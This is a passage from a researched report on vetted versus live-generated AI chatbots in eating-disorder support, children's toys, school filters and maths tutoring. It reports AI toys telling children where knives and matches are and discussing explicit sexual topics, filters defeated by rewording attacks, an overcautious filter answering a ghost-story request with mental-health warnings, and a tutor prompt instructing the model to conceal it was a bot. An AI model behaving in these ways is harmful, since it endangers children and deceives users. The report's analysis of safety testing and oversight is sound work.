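NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that traffic had surged by 600%, partly because people were trying to trick the chatbot, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been "off messaging". That is about 25 messages, and the percentage is low partly because it counts messages on every subject. If, hypothetically, only 200 of the messages were answers to questions about weight or dieting, 25 bad answers would be one in eight. Maxwell had received bad answers without trying to trick the chatbot, after asking an ordinary question and a follow-up.

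### Who had agreed to it?

Rauws said that the change was part of NEDA's contract and that Cass had kept to its terms. Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms without requiring Cass to announce them. None of the news reports quotes the contract, so we cannot tell who had the better case.

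An earlier complaint led to a similar dispute. In October 2022 Tessa advised Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over crisps. The text was quickly removed after she reported it. Rauws told Michigan Public that it was scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. It could have come from Cass or from a later edit. If there had been an agreed list of approved replies, people could at least have checked whether the text was on it.

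Rauws also recalled an incident in early 2023 when NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature and Cass corrected it. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant. If it happened as Rauws described, NEDA had seen the new feature's output without realising what it was, which is plausible because generated and scripted sentences look the same on a phone.

The researchers had tested a particular set of replies and the rules for choosing among them. Tessa kept its name and reputation when Cass changed how the chatbot produced its text, and NEDA was still citing the trial result in May 2023. Sharp and colleagues warned against assuming that a chatbot's results will hold after an upgrade. In Texas, the state board has to vote to correct a page number in Bluebonnet, whereas Tessa went from vetted replies to live ones without the knowledge of NEDA, the charity that had it on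 its website.

### Controls that would have revealed the switch

Software can check that a scripted chatbot sends only approved replies. It runs each approved reply through a hash function, which turns text into a short string of characters that changes completely if a single letter changes, and stores the resulting hashes in a list. Before the chatbot sends a message, the software computes the message's hash and looks for it on the list. The diet advice Tessa gave Maxwell would not have matched anything, so the software could have blocked it and alerted NEDA. If a reply includes the user's name, the software has to check the reply before the name is added.

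NEDA could also have written a hash of the whole list of approved replies into its contract, and any added reply would have changed the hash. However, the check has to run somewhere the vendor can't quietly switch it off, such as the charity's own server. It also wouldn't catch an approved reply used in the wrong place, such as "Pat yourself on the back."

A contract can require the vendor to give notice before it changes how the product generates text, and let the customer stay on the old version. NEDA paid nothing for Tessa and may have had little bargaining power, but it could have refused to let its name be used on a product without such a clause. The clause should list the important kinds of change, such as a move from selecting replies to generating them or a switch to a new model. Otherwise a vendor can treat a new language model as a routine upgrade.

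The same kinds of change should trigger a new approval, but correcting a typing error should not. For a generative feature, that approval would have to rest on tests. Maxwell found the fault in a single conversation, so a few eating disorder specialists would probably have found it in a morning. Vice reported that NEDA asked its helpline volunteers to test the chatbot, but that was in spring 2023, after the change. A casual test may also miss the problem. When Vice's reporter wrote "I hate my body", Tessa did not reply.

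Anyone routinely reading the transcripts would have noticed the switch to generated answers long before finding a harmful one. A small sample would probably contain none of the rare harmful messages, but a reader with the script at hand could detect the switch from a single reply that wasn't in it. If 5% of messages were generated (another invented figure), a random sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. At the developers' reading speed, all 25,000 messages would have taken about ten hours to read. Chan and colleagues had recommended regular review even for a "finalized" program, in an article published the month before Tessa launched on NEDA's site. Transcripts like these contain intimate details, and Rauws cited users' privacy when declining to describe the early 2023 incident, so an operator needs to get users' consent for this review from the start.

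### Woebot and the American regulator

Woebot, another chatbot with replies written in advance, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It took users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Scripts appeal to developers because they let them control every reply. Woebot Health claimed in DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* that its chatbot still formed a bond with users comparable to that between patients and human therapists. The company was describing its own product, but if the claim is even partly true, a chatbot can keep people's trust without generating its own replies.

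Woebot Health retired the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025) that this was because meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for marketing authorisation was costly and difficult. The requirements had been a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the FDA gave the company's product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation in 2021. That status can speed up a review but does not replace it.

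Woebot therefore faced an expensive review even though its replies were vetted. The FDA wants evidence that a treatment works, which reading a script cannot provide. An FDA official said in a meeting reported by Law360 that the agency typically asks for double-blind randomised trials of digital mental health treatments without AI. The official added that generative products might need further controls.

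Whether a product needs FDA review depends largely on its maker's intended use. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) covers products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, whether or not they are scripted. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products without FDA review, and a companion chatbot that teenagers confide in can avoid review the same way. A scripted chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression can therefore face stricter review than a generative one marketed only as someone to talk to.

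By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page kept by an app maker, reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 by late September 2026 but still included no generative AI device for a mental health condition.

The FDA has no settled policy on generative devices yet. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, summarised in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). In it, the agency asks 26 questions and suggests grading devices partly by how independently they act. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Reuter's *How should the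 FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

An FDA pilot already makes a trade of this kind. Participants can offer their devices without premarket authorisation while they collect data on real patients, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA has admitted the British company Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, but notes that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot work. Woebot closed over the cost of authorisation, and about a year later a generative product could reach patients without it. However, a clinician oversees Limbic's service, and it excludes people with certain conditions, which Woebot's app, sold without prescription, could not do as reliably.

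FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the advisers' view that when a device changes after release, its function should not shift away from its intended use. A manufacturer can already get future changes approved in advance by describing them in a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan can specify a new scripted reply word for word, but FDA (2025) asks in its slides how specific a plan can be for generative devices. The manufacturer may not control the change, because many products run on a model rented from another company. Katten, a law firm, notes that monitoring may also have to cover that underlying model. If the supplier updates it without notice, the maker of a therapy chatbot would be in much the same position as NEDA in 2022.

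## Live AI for children: talking toys, Character.AI and a school chatbot

Many toy makers rent their language models from other companies. They put a microphone and speaker in a teddy bear or small robot and connect it over the internet to the model, which composes an answer to whatever the child says. Companies market these toys for children aged 3 to 12, but *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that most run on the same technology as chatbots for adults. OpenAI bars children under 13 from using its models but lets toy makers build on them if they keep minors safe.

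An earlier talking toy, Mattel's Hello Barbie, used prewritten lines. The doll, sold in 2015, sent recordings of the child's voice to a server, where software picked the most relevant of several thousand lines. It could mention something the child had said weeks earlier. As with the original Tessa, a reviewer could read every line but could not foresee every moment when the doll might use it. Mattel withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy, which vetting the lines could not have prevented.

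### What the toys said in 2025

Murray and colleagues wrote their report for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published yearly warnings about dangerous toys for four decades. They bought four AI toys but tested only three, because the fourth could not stay online long enough. The three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a robot with a screen; and Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot.

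The researchers asked the toys about dangerous things around the house. Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes advised them to ask an adult. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, said where matches and plastic bags were likely to be, and Grok did so only for plastic bags. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could switch to other models. When it ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. A safety test of the default model therefore covers only one version of the toy.

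In short conversations about sex, drugs and violence, all three toys tended to avoid the question or suggest asking a grown-up, though Kumma often gave some information first. The researchers then kept talking to the toys for ten minutes to an hour. Grok kept to its limits. Kumma discussed explicit sexual topics in detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers conceded that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. But a child might repeat a word heard elsewhere, and in one conversation a single word was enough to prompt Kumma to discuss sexual topics.

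The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so these results are samples, not error rates. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) does report a percentage: 27% of the outputs from three AI toys were judged inappropriate for children. Safety testers usually ask awkward questions on purpose, so the share in ordinary play is probably lower.

Parents will disagree about some answers. Miko 3 described the Bible's stories as a mix of history and imagination. Some families would accept that answer, while others would not want a robot to give it to a five-year-old. Parents will also disagree about political answers, such as Miiloo's about Taiwan.

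Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game meant for players of 17 and over, and started talking about the game. This happened even with one researcher who had set it up to recognise his voice. A tester who typed questions into the underlying model would not have found this fault.

### Why long conversations are hard to test

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A language model bases each reply on the toy maker's instructions and the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. As the conversation grows, the instructions become a smaller part of that text. A reply that strays a little also makes it easier for the next one to stray further.

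Miko 3 largely avoided this because, in its usual mode, it retained nothing between prompts. A researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what the colour was, but the robot could not tell him. This makes it dull to talk to but easier to test, because it handles the hundredth question the same way as the first.

Short tests can be badly misleading for a toy that remembers earlier parts of a conversation. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an unsuitable reply is 1 in 10,000 for each of the first 50 replies in a conversation and 1 in 100 for each reply after that. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations of five replies each has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a child who keeps the toy talking for 100 replies has about a 40% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply.

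The tester could hold longer conversations, but 1,000 hour-long ones would take one person about seven months. Software can play the child and hold them much faster in text. But testing in text would miss faults like Miko's mishearing, and a model imitating a six-year-old may not change the subject the way a six-year-old does.

OpenAI's method of replaying users' conversations with an earlier model is less useful for talking toys. If Kumma's worst replies built on its own earlier replies, replaying another model's conversation might never produce them. A company launching its first toy also has no real conversations to replay.

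### Kumma's withdrawal and return

Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI told journalists that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and changed it after an internal safety audit. By December the bear was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer gave lessons on matches or sexual practices, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

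The fix seems to have lasted. When PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even longer ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The fix had taken about a month, less time than Texas needed to change Bluebonnet's online files. Because the model runs on a server, a fix like this can also reach toys that children already own.

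The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers in 2025. A company spokesperson promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but the toy gave explicit answers again in tests in 2026. Another toy in those tests, the GoLabs AI Panda, gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

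PIRG can test only a few toys a year. Campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone, and many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon first replied that it required sellers to obey the law. Ten days later, it was removing many AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

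A big retailer such as Amazon has the kind of power over toy makers that Texas had over textbook publishers, because few toy makers can afford to lose the sales. But Amazon can only test a sample of a toy's answers, and the maker could switch to another AI model the day after the toy passes.

### Bans in California and New York

California has gone further and banned making or selling toys for children under 16 that include a "companion chatbot". Senate Bill 867 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate unanimously, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 10 September 2026. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), and expires on 1 January 2031.

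New York followed on 24 November with a ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. Violators face penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The five-year ban starts on 22 February 2027, so shops in both states could still sell the toys for Christmas 2026. By June 2026 there was also a bill in Congress, and one in Maryland had failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

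Neither ban depends on whether anyone has reviewed the toy's words. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the California law, which defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. New York's law also depends on the relationship the software is meant to sustain, according to GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026). A bear that plays a recorded bedtime story when squeezed probably falls outside both bans.

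Hello Barbie would be a harder case. Writers had prepared all of the doll's lines, but software chose among them in response to the child, and the doll remembered details for weeks. California's broad definition of AI might cover the doll. A toy with a live model that forgets everything after each prompt might escape the ban because it sustains no relationship. The ban could therefore apply to a manufacturer that vetted every line but not to one that vetted nothing. That makes sense if the main worry is that children will become attached to the toys, but much less sense if the worry is what the toys tell them.

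Padilla, who wrote the California bill, argued that the pause would give the state time to set safety standards. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, replied that researchers know very little about how children use these toys and that a sales ban would keep it that way until 2031. He also cited Kumma as evidence that public scrutiny works. The rabbit's second failure weakens that argument, since its maker had been through the same scrutiny. His point about research is stronger, although researchers can still study the toys in other states and countries, where families will go on buying them.

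### How a runtime filter works

A company that generates answers live can put a filter between the child and the model. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a filter for school chatbots that checks both the pupil's message and the chatbot's reply.

The first check looks for about 20,000 words associated with harm. Some of them also turn up in innocent questions, so the researchers score each word by how much more common it is in unsafe messages than in safe ones. If *a* unsafe messages contain the word and *b* do not, while *c* safe messages contain it and *d* do not, its score is

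*S* = [(*a* + 1) / (*b* + 1)] ÷ [(*c* + 1) / (*d* + 1)]

The added ones prevent division by zero. A word found in 99 of 1,000 unsafe messages and 9 of 1,000 safe ones would score about 11. The highest-scoring words block a message at once, and the rest count only after a closer look at the context.

For that closer look, a small language model estimates the probability that each sentence is harmful, and the filter uses the highest estimate. It blocks the message if that estimate is above 0.92 and lets it through if it is 0.04 or below. If the estimate is in between, the chatbot answers under extra instructions for one of seven subjects, such as bullying or dangerous substances. The instructions cover what to refuse, which risks to explain and what to offer instead.

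Finally, the filter checks the reply in blocks of 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and stops the reply if any block looks harmful.

Any filter can miss harmful messages or block harmless ones, and a stricter threshold reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. Researchers often measure both with an F1 score, which is high only if the filter catches most of the harmful messages and most of what it flags is harmful. On the team's own test set, EGS scored 0.852 and the better of two rival filters scored 0.736.

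A filter with a good F1 score can still work badly in a classroom, where harmful messages are rare and false alarms add up, as they would for EduPanel's reviewers. A filter that catches 85% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones has an F1 score of 0.85 on a test set that is half harmful. In a school where only 10 of 10,000 messages are harmful, it would wrongly flag about 1,500. If it blocked them all, about 15% of questions would go unanswered. This is a good reason for EGS to have a middle category, in which doubtful questions get a careful answer instead of a refusal.

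A cautious answer can still be wrong. In one example from Fei and colleagues, a pupil asks for some urban horror stories. The chatbot tells some when it runs without EGS, but with EGS it warns that such stories may cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and suggests talking to a trusted person if the pupil has been feeling low. The researchers present this as a success. A teenager who wanted a ghost story would call it a false alarm, and an English teacher might agree.

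The measured rate of harmful replies with EGS depends heavily on the grading scheme. In a test on harmful requests written for school settings, EGS cut the share of replies that went along with the request from 34.67% to 2.13% under one scheme. Under a stricter scheme, it cut the share with the worst possible score from 65.87% to 35.6%. Both are large improvements, but the remaining rates differ by a factor of nearly 17. The stricter scheme may mark down replies that discuss a risk at length without clearly refusing, or the more lenient one may accept harmful details because they come with a warning.

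EGS also helped against deliberate attacks. One attack program rewords a forbidden request until the model complies, and EGS cut its success rate from 74.25% to 6.23%. A determined pupil could presumably still get through occasionally.

Conversations can also drift slowly into harm, sometimes without any single harmful sentence. The researchers admit that checking a reply block by block can miss harm that only the wider context reveals. When a PIRG tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the tester left, the robot replied that it would be very sad. A filter for sex, violence or abuse would not stop that sentence, but a child who hears something like it at the end of every session may find it hard to put the toy down.

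### Reviewing feedback before the student sees it

An automated check can be more thorough when the user isn't waiting for an answer. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) proposes a second model, the DeanLLM, that evaluates AI-written comments on university assignments before students receive them. The DeanLLM checks for poor teaching and invented facts as well as harmful content. If a comment fails, the tutor model can use the evaluation to write a better one.

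False alarms do much less harm here than in a live chat. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are faulty, and that the DeanLLM rejects 80 of those along with 90 of the 900 sound ones. The tutor model then has to rewrite 170 comments, more than half of them needlessly, but this only takes some computer time. Of the 830 comments that pass first time, 20 are faulty, which is an error rate of 2.4% instead of 10%. A student who has waited a day for feedback won't notice another minute, but a child would soon stop using a talking bear that went silent for a minute after every question.

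Like Duolingo's evaluators, the DeanLLM may share the misconceptions of the model that writes the comments. A lecturer could read a sample of the approved ones to find out how often that happens.

### Character.AI's Stories

Some companies restrict what the user can do instead of checking more of what the model writes. Character.AI, where people talk to AI characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for under-18s and offered them Stories, interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and a genre, then chooses among branches of the plot.

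A model still writes the scenes as the story unfolds, so nobody can review them before the user sees them. If it wrote a disturbing scene unprompted, only a filter could stop it. The narrower format does help by limiting what a teenager can enter. A user who mostly chooses among branches has fewer ways to lead the model towards a dangerous subject, and a story gives less opportunity for a long private conversation about the user's own troubles.

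Character.AI could instead have offered branching stories that people had reviewed before release. A story with three options at each of eight points has 9,841 scenes if the branches never rejoin. At two minutes a scene, reading them all would take about 330 hours. If the three branches rejoin after each choice, as they often do in printed gamebooks, the story needs only 25 scenes, and a reviewer can read them in under an hour. The reviewer would also have to check that each shared scene makes sense after all three of the scenes that lead into it.

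A vetted library would hold only the stories that somebody had prepared, whereas users can ask a live model for a story about almost any combination of characters. A few hundred stories about the most popular characters might satisfy many teenagers, but probably not those who came to the service to invent their own.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the service would keep running and that user data would pass to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The operator of a live service has to keep transcripts to look for harmful replies afterwards, and if it goes bankrupt, those transcripts are among the assets it can sell. The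 exception protects only users the company knows are minors, so a 15-year-old who had claimed to be 18 would presumably count as an adult.

### Rori's 8,000 conversations

Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, had a better record with live AI. In *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 8,000 conversations meant to persuade pupils that they could get better at maths through effort. Filters checked both the pupils' messages and the model's. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, rarely wrote anything inappropriate, and the researchers advised designers to focus more on moderating what pupils typed.

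GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so Rori's results are a poor guide to how often today's models go wrong, and 8,000 conversations are too few to rule out rare but serious failures. Still, Kumma behaved far worse than Rori despite running on a newer model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PIRG's researchers were trying to provoke the toy and Rori's pupils mostly weren't. But Rori also had a set topic and filters designed for children, while FoloToy did not claim on its website to have strong safeguards.

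Newer systems should do better, but benchmark results are easier to find than counts from real classrooms. Fei and colleagues tested EGS with five current models, including GPT-5.4, and it improved the scores of all five. They say EGS is already running in a production system and works well there, but their measured results come from test sets, and they recruited no students.

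## A classroom trial of prewritten hints and supervised AI tutoring

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi, a British company with an online maths platform for schools, compared prewritten hints with live chat during lessons. The trial involved 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, from five secondary schools. When pupils got a question wrong, some read a hint that people had written in advance and others chatted with a tutor. In about half of the chats, an AI model drafted the tutor's messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, reports the results.

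### How the trial worked

Eedi's questions are multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer points to a particular misconception. A pupil who thinks that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, for example, has probably added the tops and then the bottoms. The software can therefore pick a hint that fits the mistake. Eedi has more than 60,000 questions, so one hint for each wrong answer would come to over 180,000 hints.

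The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to hints and 74 to tutoring. In the tutoring group, the platform also randomised each chat, so a pupil might get a human tutor after one mistake and the AI after the next. The AI was LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Its prompt included an explanation of the pupil's misconception and instructions to ask questions without giving the answer away. One of 17 qualified teachers read each of the AI's drafts and approved, edited or replaced it. The same teachers ran the chats without AI, and the pupil's screen looked the same either way.

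| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Resolved the misconception | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the next topic's first question right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals. If the researchers' statistical model is sound, each has a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

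Guessing inflates the figures in the first two rows. Having already ruled out one of four options, a pupil who guessed on the second attempt would be right a third of the time. The researchers counted a misconception as resolved if the pupil got any of up to three later attempts right, which guessing alone would achieve two times in three. On the next topic, a guess would be right only 25% of the time.

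### What the hints lost

On the second attempt, pupils who had chatted did 26 to 28 percentage points better than pupils who had read a hint. This overstates the advantage of chatting, because they were answering the question they had just discussed. On the next topic, the advantage was about 5 points for human tutors, with an interval that just includes zero, and 10 points for supervised AI. Pupils who had needed no help on the previous topic got 69.0% of the next-topic questions right, 13 points more than pupils who had read a hint and 3 points more than pupils tutored by supervised AI.

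This gap is a rare measurement of how much is lost when prewritten hints cover fewer situations and can't respond to the pupil. Eedi's hints were already matched to the pupil's mistake, which most workbooks can't do. But a fixed hint provides no way to find out that the pupil misread the question, or to offer a second explanation when the first one fails. It is also easy to ignore. Craig Barton, who helped build Eedi, points out in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that a pupil can click past a sentence in two seconds. A publisher could recover some of that loss without a live model by making the pupil answer a short question about the hint before going on.

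The gap doesn't measure the effect of vetting. People wrote the hints, so that group saw no AI text, and a teacher wrote or approved every message in the other two groups. Isolating that effect would have required AI-written hints with and without review, or AI chats that nobody approved. The hints may still be a fair substitute for vetted AI hints. Google and Eedi cite a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari in which maths help generated by ChatGPT produced learning gains equivalent to those from help written by human tutors.

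Some of the 3,301 hints in the analysis went to pupils in the tutoring group. If a pupil cancelled a chat before the first message arrived, the platform showed a hint instead, and the researchers included it in the total. Pupils in a hurry probably learn less from any kind of help, so including these hints could make hints look less effective than they are. If both groups had triggered help equally often, about 950 of the hints would have come from cancelled chats. The real number is probably lower, because the hint group made more mistakes.

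### Supervised AI compared with tutors alone

Supervised AI's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic attracted the most attention. The interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised AI was better. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because the 971 chats came from only 74 pupils and chats with the same pupil tend to turn out alike. The analysis adjusted for each pupil's earlier performance, but that may not account for all of the similarity.

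Barton reports that Bibi Groot, who co-led the study, favours the explanation that LearnLM made pupils work out where they had gone wrong, while the teachers tended to spot the misconception and fix it as fast as possible. Extra time may also have helped. In a simulation after the trial, supervised chats took 5.1 minutes on average and the tutors' own chats took 3.9. The 66.2% is the joint result of a model and a teacher, so the trial can't show how LearnLM would have done alone.

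### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

The teachers sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. Most of their edits to the rest had little to do with accuracy. In 44.3% of cases they changed the pace, typically to let a pupil who had found the answer return to the lesson instead of answering LearnLM's question about why it was right. In another 19.5% they adjusted the tone, and they deleted many emojis.

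After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited drafts again and found five errors but no harmful content. Three drafts misstated the question or the pupil's answer, one gave the wrong highest common factor, and one contained the Chinese word for "triangle". Correcting the highest common factor took a one-character edit, the same as deleting an emoji, so the length of an edit doesn't reliably show how important it is.

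Google and Eedi give the error rate as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. But the later review covered only the 926 drafts that teachers had changed, so the five errors found are ones that teachers caught. The number of errors in drafts that teachers approved unchanged is unknown.

If the teachers caught only a third of the wrong drafts, as the doctors did in Biro's simulation, then LearnLM wrote about 15 wrong drafts, and ten of them reached pupils. Those 15 would still be only 0.4% of all drafts. The teachers may well have done better because they were checking familiar school maths, although automation bias could have affected them too.

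Even the pessimistic figure would not cancel out chat's advantage over hints. A chat had about eight drafts, so 1,000 chats would contain about 33 wrong drafts before any checking. If each one made a pupil get the next topic's first question wrong, supervised AI would still be ahead, because its 10-point lead over hints means 100 more correct answers per 1,000 pupils. The comparison ignores harmful messages, which matter far more than a wrong number.

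*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same approval figures. It argues that if teachers needed to revise nearly a quarter of the messages, even a model trained for teaching may not reliably judge what a pupil needs without human oversight. The edits support this conclusion, since without a teacher, pupils would have received about 400 drafts that pushed them too far or held them back. A runtime filter for harmful content would have passed all of those drafts.

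### The rule of three

The first section's limit of 0.3% for a clean test of 1,000 replies comes from a simple rule. Suppose each message has the same small probability *p* of being harmful. The probability that *n* messages contain no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

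Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 3,617 messages, the limit is 0.083%, or about 830 harmful messages per million. This figure would be right if someone had checked every draft and found no harm. But the later review left out the unedited drafts, so the figure holds only if teachers would have changed all harmful drafts. If they would have changed only half of them, the limit doubles to about 1,660 per million.

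The rule also assumes that messages are independent, but harmful ones tend to occur in the same conversation. Barton wrote that "over 3,000 conversations" had produced no safeguarding issues, but that figure matches the number of drafts. At eight drafts per conversation, there were only about 450 conversations, and finding no issues in 450 gives an upper limit of about 0.7%. Some dangers depend more on the pupil than on the model, such as a child mentioning self-harm during a maths lesson. For those, the limit should be based on the 74 pupils in the tutoring group, which makes it 4%.

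Nothing here suggests that LearnLM wrote any harmful messages, but the trial was too small to rule out a rate as high as 830 per million. To bring that limit down to one in a million, reviewers would need to check three million messages without finding a harmful one, about 830 times as many as in this trial.

### How many pupils one tutor can supervise

During the trial, teachers switched between supervising LearnLM and writing their own messages within the same lesson, so the researchers couldn't compare the time each took. They ran an informal simulation afterwards. Six tutors played pupils and started a new chat every minute, while six others answered them. Each run ended when the answering tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a pupil waiting for more than a minute.

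| | Tutor alone | Tutor approving LearnLM's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Minutes per chat | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

With LearnLM, tutors could handle 50% more chats at once, but each chat took longer, so they completed only 16% more per hour. If all 30 pupils in a class needed help at once, the school would need about nine tutors with LearnLM instead of 13 or 14 without it.

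In the simulation, tutors worked at their limit, where careful checking is hardest. At 41 chats an hour and eight drafts a chat, a tutor has about 11 seconds to read the pupil's message, check the draft and make any changes. The first section's example of per-message approval allowed almost the same time, 10 seconds. A company that staffed the service to get the full saving could not assume its tutors would catch as much as the trial's tutors did.

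Nearly all of the £0.861 pays the tutor. Google and Eedi put the model's share at £0.0037, so a chat without a tutor would cost less than half a penny. That saving makes it tempting to remove the tutor, and Eedi plans to move in that direction. Barton says the AI would run independently and the software would alert a human moderator when a conversation went off track.

That would replace per-message approval with live generation and an alarm. The alarm would have to detect frustrated pupils as well as dangerous messages, since pacing was the tutors' most common reason for stepping in. Eedi would also have to rewrite some of LearnLM's instructions. Those used in the trial required the model to conceal that it was a bot, and included a sample reply reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. That reminder was more or less true while a tutor approved each message, but it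 would be false without that approval.

According to Eedi's *Launched*, its second trial with Google involves 1,525 pupils in ten schools and compares four groups: fixed content, human tutors, and two versions of the AI tutor, one with extra information about the pupil. A tutor still reviews every message in both AI groups, so this trial can't measure what approval adds either. It does fix other weaknesses of the first trial. Its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), specifies that each pupil stays in one group throughout and that the main outcome is an independent standardised test. Barton expected the results by September 2026.

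Either trial could test the tutors' contribution without removing them entirely. Tutors could review every draft and block anything wrong or harmful, while the software randomly discarded half of their changes to pace and tone. The pupils' later answers would then show whether those changes were worth the tutors' time.

### Harvard's physics tutor

In another well-known trial, the human work was done before students talked to the AI. In autumn 2023 Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard tested an AI tutor on 194 students in an introductory physics course. Each student learned one topic in class and another at home with the AI. Half started in class and half started with the AI. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes, and Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that they learned about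 twice as much with the AI.

Staff prepared the material behind the Harvard physics tutor's replies, but the model worded each reply live. Harvard's article describes the tutor's conversations as "pre-vetted", which could suggest that staff had approved the replies. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin gave the model all the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class, and told it to keep its answers short and reveal one step at a time. GOV.UK Chat also uses approved material, but it has to search thousands of pages for the relevant passage, whereas the physics tutor had a solution for every exercise it was going to discuss.

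The trial compared this tutor with a good class, so the result doesn't show how much the prepared solutions contributed. The trial covered two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, and staff supervised the home sessions over Zoom. Kestin later found the tutor promising for basic homework problems but not for advanced ones. Test scores can also improve even when some replies are wrong, as happened with Campus AI's exercises.

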